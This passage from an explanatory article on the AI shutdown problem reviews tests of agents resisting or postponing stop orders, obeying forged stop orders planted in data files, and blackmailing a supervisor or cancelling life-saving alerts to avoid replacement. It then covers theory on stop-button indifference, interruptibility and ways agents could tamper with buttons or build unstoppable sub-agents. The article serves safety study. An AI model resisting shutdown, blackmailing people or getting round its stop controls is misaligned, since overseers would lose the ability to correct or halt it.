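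Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future models probably will unless developers intervene. He doubts that the maths problems support a conclusion about systems whose actions would lead to catastrophe. He points out that the models weren't doing anything harmful, and that after the instruction to allow shutdown, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which already had a reputation for unusual safety risks. That point is fair, but o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 without the instruction. Thorstad also cites the DeepMind result as evidence that clearer instructions remove the problem, although that result doesn't cover Grok 4. His other concern, that this was a single study of a single task, is weaker now that researchers have tested stop orders on ordinary programming work.

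### Signed stop orders

ShutdownMod, the October 2026 test by Biyani and colleagues, inserts stop orders into transcripts of agents at work. It can use almost any transcript, including one produced by a different model from the one being tested. The 63,000 tests gave each of seven models 50 tasks in each of three settings, with six stop orders tried at ten points in each task. One order was a bare request to stop. The others were notices of an emergency halt by a human overseer, a failure elsewhere that needed the agent's resources, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, or a nearly exhausted budget of tokens, the units of text a model processes.

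The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the order's digital signature. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can verify. The model's instructions identified the trusted operator's key in advance, and a separate program checked the signature. The signature covered the order, the task and the time, which makes it harder to reuse an old order elsewhere.

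Agents counted as non-compliant if they carried on, postponed stopping or refused. The overall non-compliance rate was 0.8% on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on developer sessions, but rates differed widely between models. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rates on command-line tasks (11.7%) and developer sessions (6.1%), while DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest on software repairs (3.6%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% in any setting.

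These figures leave out replies that neither stopped nor did any further work, such as empty or badly formatted ones. Including them shows how often an order failed to produce a registered stop, and raises the rates to 3.2%, 9.7% and 3.3%. Some of those replies may have been failed attempts to stop that used the wrong format, so the larger figures probably overstate disobedience.

A separate model sorted the explanations that agents gave for not stopping. The table shows each explanation's share of the non-compliant replies.

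| Stated reason | Software repairs | Command-line tasks | Developer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Agrees to stop, but chooses "postpone" | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| Takes the order as a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| No reason | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
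| Other | 7.8% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

The agents that agreed to stop but chose "postpone" seem more likely to have picked the wrong option by mistake than to have resisted. In the developer sessions, they account for nearly half of the failures after a bare request to stop, the order that produced the most failures. Qwen's failure rate for that order was 18.2%, which may be partly due to the wording of the reply options.

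Other results are consistent with agents resisting in order to finish a task that somebody still wants done. The order announcing that the task had been cancelled produced the least non-compliance in all three settings. When agents carried on after a scheduled shutdown and gave a reason, they most often said that the task came first. On the software repairs, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the transcript to 1.2% near the end, and more agents near the end said that they had almost finished. In one response to the budget warning, Kimi K3 treated the order as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

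The pattern is not consistent, though. In the developer sessions, the timing of the order made little difference. On the command-line tasks, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% for orders near the start to 2.9% for orders near the end, largely because it stopped calling the orders suspicious. The six orders also differ in several ways, so a low rate after a cancellation could be due more to the wording than to the loss of the task.

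Agents sometimes failed to comply with a stop order even after its signature had been verified. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant replies came after the checking program had confirmed that the order was genuine, though these were less than 1% of all replies in that setting. On the command-line tasks, Qwen failed to comply in 1.8% of the cases where it had received confirmation and 28.7% of the cases where it hadn't. The confirmation may not explain this difference, because Qwen controlled when to request a check and may have done so mainly when it was already likely to stop.

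On the two sets of benchmark tasks, agents that did not comply with the stop order usually issued another command without formally postponing or refusing, so monitoring for open refusals would miss most of these failures. In the developer sessions, however, 70.5% of the non-compliant replies were formal postponements or refusals.

As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that persuaded its operator never to ask for a shutdown would get a perfect score on ShutdownMod. In the maths-problem experiment, a model can interfere with a shutdown mechanism, but only after it receives a notice of what will happen. Neither test includes an operator whom the model could mislead over days or weeks.

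### Ignoring genuine orders and obeying forged ones

Before they added signatures, Biyani and colleagues ran the same six orders as plain text. On the software repairs, the share of orders that did not stop the agent ranged from 0% for Grok 4.6 to 16% for DeepSeek, with Qwen at 8.7% and Kimi at 11.0%. The share was generally higher on the command-line tasks. The table shows the command-line results beside those for planted orders, where stopping was the wrong response.

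| Model, on command-line tasks | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | No signature, "emergency halt" wording only | Planted "emergency halt" orders obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 18% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 4% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
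| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |

Empty and badly formatted replies count as failures in the first column of figures, to match the runs without signatures. By this count, six of the seven models stopped more reliably when a signature was available. DeepSeek did much worse, perhaps because it had trouble with the signing procedure and its reply format.

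Like Ash on Discord, an agent that can't check where a stop order came from has to judge it by how it looks. If the agent demands more proof, it tends to ignore more genuine orders as well as more forged ones. The table shows a similar pattern. Gemini and GPT-5.6-Sol rarely ignored a genuine order and often obeyed a planted one, while Qwen and Fable 5 did the reverse. Biyani and colleagues conclude that without a way to check the source, agents trade one failure for the other.

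The trade-off looks milder when genuine and planted orders have the same wording. All the planted orders used the emergency-halt message, the genuine order that agents obeyed most readily. Fable 5 ignored that message in 4% of genuine cases and obeyed it in 1 of 32 planted cases. Kimi and DeepSeek never ignored the genuine version, and each obeyed 5 of the 32 planted ones. These models seem to have distinguished the orders by where they appeared, since genuine ones arrived in the conversation or at the end of a command's output and planted ones were inside a data file. Much of Fable 5's overall 23% rate of ignoring genuine orders comes from the budget warning, after which it carried on in 70% of cases.

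The figures for that one message allow a rough comparison of Gemini and Fable 5. Let *g* be the share of such messages that are genuine, and suppose that ignoring a genuine order is as bad as obeying a planted one. Gemini ignores no genuine orders and obeys 81% of planted ones, so its error rate is 0.81 × (1 − *g*). Fable 5 ignores 4% of genuine orders and obeys 3% of planted ones, so its error rate is 0.04 × *g* + 0.03 × (1 − *g*). Gemini makes fewer mistakes only if more than about 95% of such messages are genuine. This estimate is based on 50 genuine orders and 32 planted ones per model, and the threshold changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

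In principle, a signature lets an agent avoid both mistakes, but only if the agent checks it. GPT-5.6-Sol requested a check in 7% of the signed command-line tests but stopped in almost all of them. The scoring counted this as full compliance, yet a model that stops without checking might also stop for a forger who merely claims to have signed the order. The experiment can't show whether it would, because every signature that the agents successfully submitted for checking on the benchmark tasks was valid, and the researchers planted forged orders only in the runs without signatures.

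Models from the same company can also differ sharply. In a smaller test that used a bare, unsigned request to stop, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to stop on 44% of 50 software repairs, while its Opus 5 and Fable 5 stopped every time. Fifteen of the nineteen models tested failed on 10% or fewer. A buyer therefore can't infer much about a model from its maker or from a test of another model.

### Threats of replacement

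The best-known experiments put a model under much more pressure. Thorstad describes work by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) in which Claude 4 had access to invented emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In another scenario, a model controlled a company's emergency alerts and could leave a person to die. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it cancelled the alerts in 65% of simulations, despite having information that they would save him.

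The researchers designed these scenarios so that a harmful act was the convenient way out. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that such results are easy to misread, since researchers deliberately introduce the conflicts, threats and opportunities. These tests are a reasonable way to find out what a model can be led to do, but they provide little evidence of how often a deployed agent will do it, because an agent about to be switched off will rarely have evidence of its supervisor's affair in its inbox.

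Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, tried to construct more ordinary situations. They used language models to write 1,396 scenarios in which nobody asks for anything harmful and the agent always has at least one harmless way to deal with the problem, then tested 21 agents on them. When threatened with shutdown or restriction, the agents took the harmful action in 15.8% of cases, compared with an average of 20.9% across all motives and 26.0% when tempted to take a shortcut. Across all scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, the agents resorted to it in 0.3% of cases.

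The 15.8% is the rate at which models committed whatever harmful act a scenario was designed to elicit, such as deceiving someone or disclosing private data, rather than the rate at which they refused to shut down. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the act had occurred, and people who reviewed a sample of 60 cases agreed with it 95% of the time. The difference between the 15.8% and the 65% in the alert scenario doesn't measure the effect of the contrived setting, because the models, the temptations and the scoring all differed. The blackmail comparison is the most informative. Models that would blackmail someone in a scene written to make it tempting almost never did so when there was an easier way out, though Chen and colleagues think that safety training against obvious crimes may also explain this.

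*AM-Bench* (2026) found that some newer models still behave badly in staged scenarios. Averaged across conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro took a harmful action in 62.1% of cases, Grok 4.20 in 36.3% and the older DeepSeek-R1 in 33.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did. Threats to a model's own continuation or to its goal tended to produce more harmful actions than other threats. With neither a threat nor an opportunity, the rates fell to nearly zero. But two small OpenAI models behaved at least as badly with an opportunity and no threat as they did under threat, so a threat of shutdown isn't always the cause of harmful actions, even in a scenario that contains one.

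In the ShutdownMod results, Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models most willing to stop and the one most easily stopped by a forged stop order. It also had the highest average rate of harmful action in *AM-Bench*, so a company that chose it for its obedience to stop orders would be choosing the model that did the most harm on that test. A developer needs to test both whether a model obeys stop orders and whether it refrains from harm when a threat appears, because these are separate abilities.

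Training can greatly change how agents behave in these scenarios. Anthropic reports that after it trained Claude on a small set of conversations in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma, Claude's rate of harmful action in the replacement tests fell to zero. These conversations involved no tools or autonomous work, so the improvement carried over to a rather different setting. Sonnet 4.6's near-zero rate in *AM-Bench* is consistent with that result. These findings support the idea that training shapes how agents respond to a threatened shutdown, but they do not show that rewards for finished tasks caused the problem.

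### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may be more likely to obey a stop order than one that believes it is doing real work, because it expects someone to be watching. Or it may be less likely to obey, because it treats the order as a puzzle and tries to get round it, as Gemini's reasoning during the maths problems suggests.

Biyani and colleagues used recorded developer sessions partly to make their tests less recognisable. They asked two outside models to rate how likely each transcript was to be a test, from 0 (real use) to 1 (a test). Before the stop order, the developer sessions averaged 0.43, compared with 0.92 for the software repairs and 0.97 for the command-line tasks. The developer sessions' average rose to 0.79 once the stop order and the agent's reply were included, so interrupting an agent evidently makes an ordinary conversation look more like a test.

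That score is not as bad as it seems, because the same judges gave a reference set of real-use transcripts an average of 0.81. The judges are better at ranking transcripts than at recognising a genuine one. Their ratings also don't show what the agent believed during the test.

Another approach is to tell the model whether the situation is real. Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 in 400 scenarios. The model took the harmful action in 21.25% of them when told that its decisions had real consequences, and in 18.75% when told that the scenario was fictional. The difference is only ten scenarios, which is small enough to be chance, though Chen and colleagues treat it as a meaningful effect. A model may also not believe what the researchers tell it.

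An agent's actions in a test can also have real consequences. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test, and independent investigators quoted by Perez thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked.

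## Making an agent indifferent to its stop button

The obvious way to fix an agent that resists shutdown is to give it two utility functions, one for normal work and one that rewards shutting down, and have it switch to the second when somebody presses its stop button. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, divides this into two tasks. The designer has to define shutdown precisely enough that the agent doesn't leave a hidden copy of itself running to pursue the old goal. The designer also has to combine the two functions so that the agent has no reason to cause or prevent the button press.

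It is hard to combine a reward for finishing work with a reward for shutting down, because the robot may still gain by blocking its button. Suppose the coffee robot scores 10 for finishing its work, 2 for shutting down after a press, and 0 for ignoring a press. If somebody presses the button, the robot will shut down, because 2 is better than 0. Before any press, though, it has a reason to block the button, since a press would lower its score from 10 to 2. With a 10% chance of a press, its expected score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, so it will block the button if doing so takes less than 0.8 off its score.

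If the values are reversed, so that work is worth 2 and shutdown is worth 10, the robot has a reason to get its button pressed. With a 10% chance of a press, its expected value is 2.8, so it would give up as much as 7.2 to guarantee one. Some designers propose agents whose only goal is shutdown, but that wouldn't suit a robot that is supposed to deliver coffee.

Setting both values to 10 keeps the agent indifferent only while its work is worth exactly 10. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will sacrifice some of its work to prevent a press if the value of shutdown is too low, and to cause one if that value is too high. A balance the designer fixes in advance can also be upset later. For example, an agent that wins the lottery can suddenly achieve much more by working, which gives it a reason to prevent its shutdown.

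A simulation in Holtman (2019), *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, shows how closely the rewards before and after a button press must match for an agent to be indifferent to the press. The agent runs a factory that builds ten cars at each step. It earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, and after that it loses 2 for each one. It can give up one car per step to lobby for an earlier or later press. When an electric car earned 1.5 after the press, the agent lobbied for a later press. At 2 it didn't lobby, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

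### The compensating term

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, proposed making the agent calculate the balance itself. In *Utility indifference* (2010), he imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An ordinary AI would take control of the detonator before betraying anyone. An AI that valued being blown up as highly as succeeding would probably skip that step, because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail, so the person could still destroy it.

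In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) changes the AI's values rather than making it believe that nobody will ever press the button. He rejects the second approach, which might seem easier, because the belief is hard to define and because giving false beliefs to a very capable system could have dangerous effects.

Soares and colleagues put the idea into a small model. The agent acts, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. Its utility is

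- *N(a, o, b)* if nobody has pressed the button
- *S(a, o, b)* + *K(a)* if somebody has

Here *N* is the utility function for normal work and *S* is the one for shutdown. The first action is *a*, the observation is *o* and the second action is *b*. The compensating term *K* is

*K(a)* = E[*N* | no press; *a*] − E[*S* | press; *a*]

where E means the expected value, given what follows the bar and the agent's first action.

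In the coffee example, *K* is 10 − 2 = 8. The 10 compensates the robot for the work it loses if the button is pressed, so it has no reason to prevent a press. Subtracting the 2 it would gain from shutting down also removes its reason to cause one. Both outcomes are now worth 10, so the robot expects 10 whatever the chance of a press. Giving up even 0.01 to change that chance would leave it with 9.99. If the work becomes worth 1,000, *K* rises to 998 and the robot remains indifferent.

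Soares and colleagues prove that this agent does shut down after a press. *K* depends only on the first action, which the agent has already taken, so it can't affect which second action is best. They also prove that before the press, the agent behaves exactly like one that has only the normal utility function and believes nobody will press the button, even though Armstrong avoided giving the AI that false belief.

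The balance applies only to outcomes that follow the same first action. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains that an agent indifferent between every outcome with a press and every outcome without one would also have to be indifferent between good work and bad, but that an agent that merely lacked a preference between those with a press and those without would not.

### No reason to stay stoppable

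Armstrong writes that an agent that plans as if nobody will press its stop button has no reason to protect the button, and may dismantle it if it needs the raw materials. The coffee robot, for example, might use the button's wire to repair its tray, even though it wouldn't cut the wire to avoid being stopped.

Soares and colleagues make the point about shutdown behaviour in general, including that of any machines the agent builds. In their example, an agent about to start a construction project must write the software for its heavy machinery. Suppose that making the machinery obey the stop button reduces the value of the work by 0.1, and that machinery still running after a press would reduce the value of the shutdown from 2 to −1,000.

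| | Machinery that obeys the button | Machinery that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses | 9.9 | 10 |
| Value of shutdown before compensation | 2 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 7.9 | 1,010 |
| Value of shutdown after compensation | 9.9 | 10 |

The agent chooses the machinery that ignores the button because the compensation offsets the disaster, leaving only the saving of 0.1 to affect its choice. The proof holds no matter how small the saving or how great the damage.

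Soares and colleagues doubt that this is easy to fix, because the failure comes from the same balancing that stops the agent from resisting. Two of their requirements can also conflict. The agent should build only machines that obey shutdown commands, and otherwise do its normal work as well as it can, but nobody has said how much of that work it should give up to stay stoppable. Requiring it to stay stoppable no matter what would go wrong too, since it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

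They say Armstrong's own version of the scheme avoids this failure. Armstrong is less confident, and lists neglecting shutdown behaviour and building disobedient sub-agents as problems that a small change might solve.

### Betting on the press

The agent also makes strange choices about events linked to the press. In another example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It expects 5 if it just watches the coin, but 10 if it builds a tiny arm that presses its stop button whenever the coin lands tails.

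This happens because the agent's compensation for a press equals what it expects to receive if the button isn't pressed. Once the arm is in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10 when there is no press. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent receives 10 in compensation. For the same reason, the agent would remove an arm that pressed the button after heads.

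The same incentive that is harmless with an arm and a coin could make an agent take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they fail. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing damage after every bad outcome so that people would press it. Soares and colleagues think this failure may be fixable. The agent would have to calculate what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, instead of treating the absence of a press as evidence of good luck.

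*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) develops a counterfactual method of this kind. In its example, a robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to adults and later earns rewards for serving drinks to people wearing them, so it gives everybody a wristband. The designers can prevent this by making the later reward depend on whether the customer *would* have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID, which the robot can't change by giving out more wristbands.

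Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this method doesn't suit cases where people want to control the agent through what actually happens, such as a stop button, where the agent must respond to a real press. Their second method, meant for these cases, ties the reward to events that the agent can't influence, such as the result of a random ID check by a human. For a stop button, the designer might use presses that would happen whatever the agent did, but would then have to define which presses those are.

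### Holtman's repairs

Holtman thinks the 2015 result is partly due to how the agent was modelled. Soares and colleagues placed the agent's utility function outside the simulated world, where nothing could damage it, so the agent had no reason to protect it. Holtman placed it inside, where the agent or something else could alter it, so his agent has the same reason to protect it as Gandhi has to refuse the pill. He proves that the agent has reason to protect even the part of the function that governs its behaviour after the button is pressed, as long as there is some chance of a press.

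Holtman also changed when the agent calculates the compensation. The 2015 formula goes back to the action before the press, while his starts from the situation at the moment of the press. In the car factory, his agent built petrol cars until the press at the end of the sixth step, then built electric ones. It never lobbied, even when he made lobbying 25 times as powerful.

An agent using Holtman's version of the 2015 formula lobbied. The formula requires the value of the work if nobody presses the button, but Holtman's simulated agent could predict the press with certainty, so that value was undefined and he had to enter zero. Armstrong had guarded against this by sending the stop signal through a random process with a tiny chance of blocking it, so that "no press" never became impossible.

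Holtman's agent still plans as if nobody will press the button. In one run, it interrupted production just before the press to improve a petrol line that it never used again. In another, it did not sacrifice even one car to protect the equipment it would need for electric cars. He solved the second problem by adding a penalty of 10,000 whenever the agent's prospects after a press fall below a set level.

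With this penalty, the agent was also no longer willing to build a second petrol-car line that nobody could halt. It would still have built an unstoppable line that made only petrol engines, since its utility function counts finished cars. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer sub-agents that they can redirect, because their own plans may change. This is plausible, but he doesn't prove it.

His agent avoids tampering with the button only if tampering reduces its output. In the simulations, the agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it lowered that step's output by 1%, was indifferent when output stayed the same, and pressed or disabled the button when doing so raised output by 1%.

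Holtman's answer is to make tampering require a lot of resources. The operators could regularly send the agent a signed message permitting it to continue, and the agent would treat a missing message as a press of the button, much as the Metropolitan Railway's drivers treated silence as a danger signal. To disable this button, the agent would have to steal the signing key or break the encryption. The same approach deals with the coin and the arm. Unlike the 2015 agent, Holtman's agent doesn't take bad odds, but if the odds are better than even, it will gamble with the arm attached unless building the arm uses some resources.

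While working on his proof, Holtman found a new failure, which he calls virtual self-sabotage:

1. The compensation subtracts what an agent with only the shutdown utility function would earn after the press.
2. The agent builds a device that detects that function and wrecks electric-car production.
3. The device never goes off in reality, because the real agent has the combined function. In the calculation it does go off, so the agent subtracts less.
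4. A press is now profitable, and the agent lobbies for an early one.

He fixed this by calculating both halves of the compensation as if the combined function were still in place, so the device has nothing to detect.

Outsiders can also interfere by offering the agent something it values. In one simulation, an agent offered free petrol cars to delete its compensating term refused four but accepted six. With a penalty of 10,000 for altering its utility function, it held out for more than 5,000 cars. Holtman warns against making such a penalty too large, because the agent might devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from meteorites, or give in to anyone who made a barely credible threat to alter it. Armstrong and O'Rourke had noticed a related weakness in their own scheme, in which an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the compensation. They suggest adjusting the formula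 slightly to give the agent a reason to keep it.

Holtman concludes that his agent meets all five of the 2015 requirements and a sixth, that it maintain the equipment it needs for a successful shutdown. His conclusion depends on the agent always being able to preserve its utility function, on the button being hard to tamper with, and on his prediction about sub-agents being correct. He has made progress on the mathematics, but much of the work is left to the people who build and guard the button.

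In his revised version, he adds that an agent can meet all six requirements and still lobby for other reasons. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) describes a later design that lets people update an agent's goals through a special terminal. He claims only that it suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate those people "partially, and sometimes fully".

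Updating the goals may also make the shutdown function easier to write. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent partway through constructing a building should stop its machinery at once or first take down what it has built. Holtman suggests that pressing the button should make the agent accept new instructions, so that people can decide how it should stop when they know what it is doing.

### Learning from interruptions

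Many systems learn by trial and error, and stopping them can affect what they learn. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Ignoring the unrewarded trip out, the average reward for the outdoor job falls from 1 to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its operators would rather it fetched boxes.

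A learning agent might also respond by disabling its button. Orseau and Armstrong mention this only as an example of what an agent may learn to do. They prove theorems and report no experiment, although people sometimes retell their paper as an experiment in which an agent disabled its button.

In the first part of the solution, the operator interrupts the robot by temporarily taking over its choice of actions, as if the robot itself had decided to go back inside. Whether this affects what the robot learns depends on the learning algorithm.

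Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates. Each entry, *Q(s, a)*, estimates the long-run reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After every step, the algorithm moves the old estimate some way towards a target:

- **Q-learning:** *r* + γ × the highest *Q(s′, a′)* for any action *a′*
- **Sarsa:** *r* + γ × *Q(s′, a′)* for the action *a′* that the robot actually takes next

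Here *r* is the reward the robot has just received, *s′* is its new state, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose the robot has just stepped outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and going back empty-handed is worth 0, and the operator forces it back half the time. If we ignore γ, Q-learning's target for stepping outside is always 1, because carrying a box is still the best action available. Sarsa's target depends on what the robot actually does. It is 1 when the robot carries a box and 0 when the operator forces it back, so the estimate settles at around 0.5.

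Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from eventually learning how best to act if it were never interrupted again. They prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions and that standard Sarsa doesn't. Sarsa gains the property with a small change, in which its update target uses an action chosen by the agent's own policy, even when the operator has forced a different one.

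One condition of the proof is that the robot keeps trying every action in every state. An operator who always interrupted it in the same place would prevent this, so Orseau and Armstrong let a press of the button take effect only with some probability, which rises towards 1. On one schedule that satisfies their proof, the probability after *n* visits to a state is 1 − 1/√*n*, or 90% after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. Such a button would not meet the emergency-stop standard for factory machines, which requires a stop that is always available.

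The proofs for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa also assume that the robot can get from any state to any other. A permanent shutdown would violate this assumption, so the proofs cover only temporary interruptions. Their results hold only in the limit, so they don't guarantee how the robot will behave during its first thousand stops. They also assume that the designer has chosen the right rewards, but a stop button matters most when the rewards are wrong.

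Orseau and Armstrong don't know whether every algorithm can easily acquire this property. Their example is policy search, which adjusts the agent's policy directly and includes the policy-gradient methods commonly used to train language models. They also leave out scheduled stops, such as a one-hour shutdown at 2 a.m. every day. An agent should prepare for those, but it can't if it has learned to act as if nobody will interrupt it.

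### An agent that already understands its switch

Safe interruptibility prevents an agent from learning through past stops to avoid future ones, but an agent that can plan may know about its switch before anyone has used it. If it also counts a stop as lost reward, it already has the same reason as the coffee robot to prevent one.

Orseau and Armstrong consider an ideal agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic, computable world, though no real computer could run it. They prove that it too can be safely interruptible, but by a weaker standard that averages its performance over time. They offer this as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down.

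The proof shows that great intelligence doesn't make resistance inevitable. But the ideal agent treats its own choices as separate from the world it is learning about. Interruptions affect only those choices, so it never counts a future interruption as a loss. A planner that knew it was a machine in a corridor, with a switch on its back, could count being interrupted as a loss.

Like Armstrong's indifferent agent, even the ideal agent has no reason to protect its switch. It learns whatever behavior would be best if nobody interrupted it. If that meant pulling out the switch's wiring for some unrelated purpose, the theorem wouldn't rule it out.

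## Three theorems on stop buttons, and agents with no preference about how long they run

Armstrong's compensating term makes an agent indifferent to its stop button by adjusting its utility function. Thornley asks which agents would interfere with their button. He proves three theorems, each from a short list of conditions. To be sure that an agent will leave its button alone, one must be sure that it breaks at least one of these conditions, so the lists show where to look for a solution. Soares and colleagues had proved similar results for agents that maximise expected utility, and Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents.

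### Leave, prevent or cause

The theorems use Thornley's three choices from earlier: the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The probability of a press is then *g*, *f* or *h* respectively, and the choice affects nothing else. The agent shuts down at once if somebody presses the button, and otherwise carries on.

By the First Theorem, an agent that prefers the outcome without a press will reliably try to prevent one, and an agent that prefers the outcome with a press will reliably try to cause one. The theorem has six conditions:

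- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows.
- Moving probability between outcomes that it values equally makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
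- It prefers a higher chance of whichever outcome it likes better.

The proof is long, but the idea is simple. All three actions lead to the same two outcomes, at different odds. Since the agent doesn't mind interfering, it picks the action most likely to lead to the outcome it prefers. Suppose the chance of a press is 10% if the coffee robot leaves the button alone, 1% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one.

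| Value of each outcome | Leave | Prevent | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work 10, shutdown 2 | 9.2 | 9.92 | 2.8 |
| Work 2, shutdown 10 | 2.8 | 2.08 | 9.2 |
| Both 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The theorem depends only on how the robot ranks the two outcomes, not on these numbers. In the bottom row, the robot has no preference between the outcomes, so it has no reason to touch the button.

### Why a useful agent usually has a preference

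An exact tie like that is rare. The Second Theorem adds a condition called completeness, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. It also keeps the conditions that preferences are transitive and don't depend on what else is on offer. If such an agent has no preference between two prospects, improving either one, however slightly, makes the agent prefer it. This is because an agent that values X and Y equally, and prefers X+ to X, must also prefer X+ to Y.

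Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can find zero to five facts in either a short run or a long run, and to be useful it must prefer more facts to fewer, at least between runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so the agent lacks a preference in at most six pairs and has one in at least 30. In most situations, then, the agent would prefer either to be stopped or to keep running, and the First Theorem applies.

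An agent that distinguishes more finely between better and worse results has more such preferences. A designer could train an agent that barely tells good work from bad, but nobody would want it.

### Paying now to influence a later press

The discussion so far has assumed that an agent loses nothing by interfering with the stop button. A real robot would have to spend time and energy on it, and might decide that it isn't worth the trouble. The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to interfere, which depends on its patience, meaning its willingness to accept less now for more later.

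Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. Suppose also that it doesn't care whether someone stops it tonight or it runs tomorrow and finds nothing.

1. It prefers nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to 50 facts today and nothing tomorrow.
2. It values 50 facts today and nothing tomorrow exactly as much as 50 facts today and a stop tonight.
3. So it prefers nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to 50 facts today and a stop tonight.

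It will therefore give up the time and energy it would have used to find 50 facts, if that prevents the stop. A more patient agent would give up more.

The general theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent of what else is on offer. It also assumes that the agent values two runs equally if they match in value at every step and the button is pressed at the same moment. It follows that for each trade-off of this kind that the agent would accept, it will also accept an early loss either to prevent a later press or to cause one, though the theorem doesn't determine which.

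A designer could make the agent impatient by giving it less reward for later results. Thornley thinks this is promising, but an agent with no patience at all would be useless, and the more patient the agent is, the more it will give up to influence the button. The approach works only if people can ensure that tampering would require the agent to give up more than it is willing to, much as Holtman hoped to do with encryption.

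### A stop order as information

Thorstad objects that the theorems describe an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it, but it drops the thing when he tells it to. The dog has one preference in general and another once someone has given an order, and only the second kind matters when people want a machine to stop.

An order can change an agent's preference by changing what the agent believes. Suppose the coffee robot gets 10 for an uneventful trip, −100 for scalding somebody and 2 for being switched off. It puts the chance of a scald at 1%, so carrying on is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. If a passer-by then shouts "stop" and the robot raises its estimate to 10%, carrying on is worth −1, so it would rather be switched off. All the conditions of the First Theorem still hold, but the robot now has a reason to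 help the passer-by reach the switch. Some designers use this effect by making an agent unsure of its own goal.

An order to stop can also matter to an agent in itself. An agent that respects people's wishes may not care in general whether it has touched its button, but still mind having blocked it after someone asked it to stop. This breaks the condition that the agent doesn't mind interfering.

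These two kinds of agent would behave differently before anyone gives an order. The robot that treats an order as a warning wants to hear it, because the warning helps it avoid scalding someone. A robot that merely dislikes disobeying might do better never to hear the order, and could take the back stairs to avoid people who might give one. The warning works only because the first robot already minds scalding people. If it cared only about coffee, all it would learn from a shout of "stop" is that someone was about to reach for the switch.

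Thornley doubts that trainers could reliably produce a dislike of interfering. If they reward the coffee robot for letting people reach its switch and penalise it for standing in the way, until it always steps aside, it may have learned not to interfere at all, or only not to stand in the way. Besides using the tricks that Soares and colleagues list, a capable agent could interfere by hiding behaviour that would make people want to stop it, making promises or threats, or setting up a decoy button.

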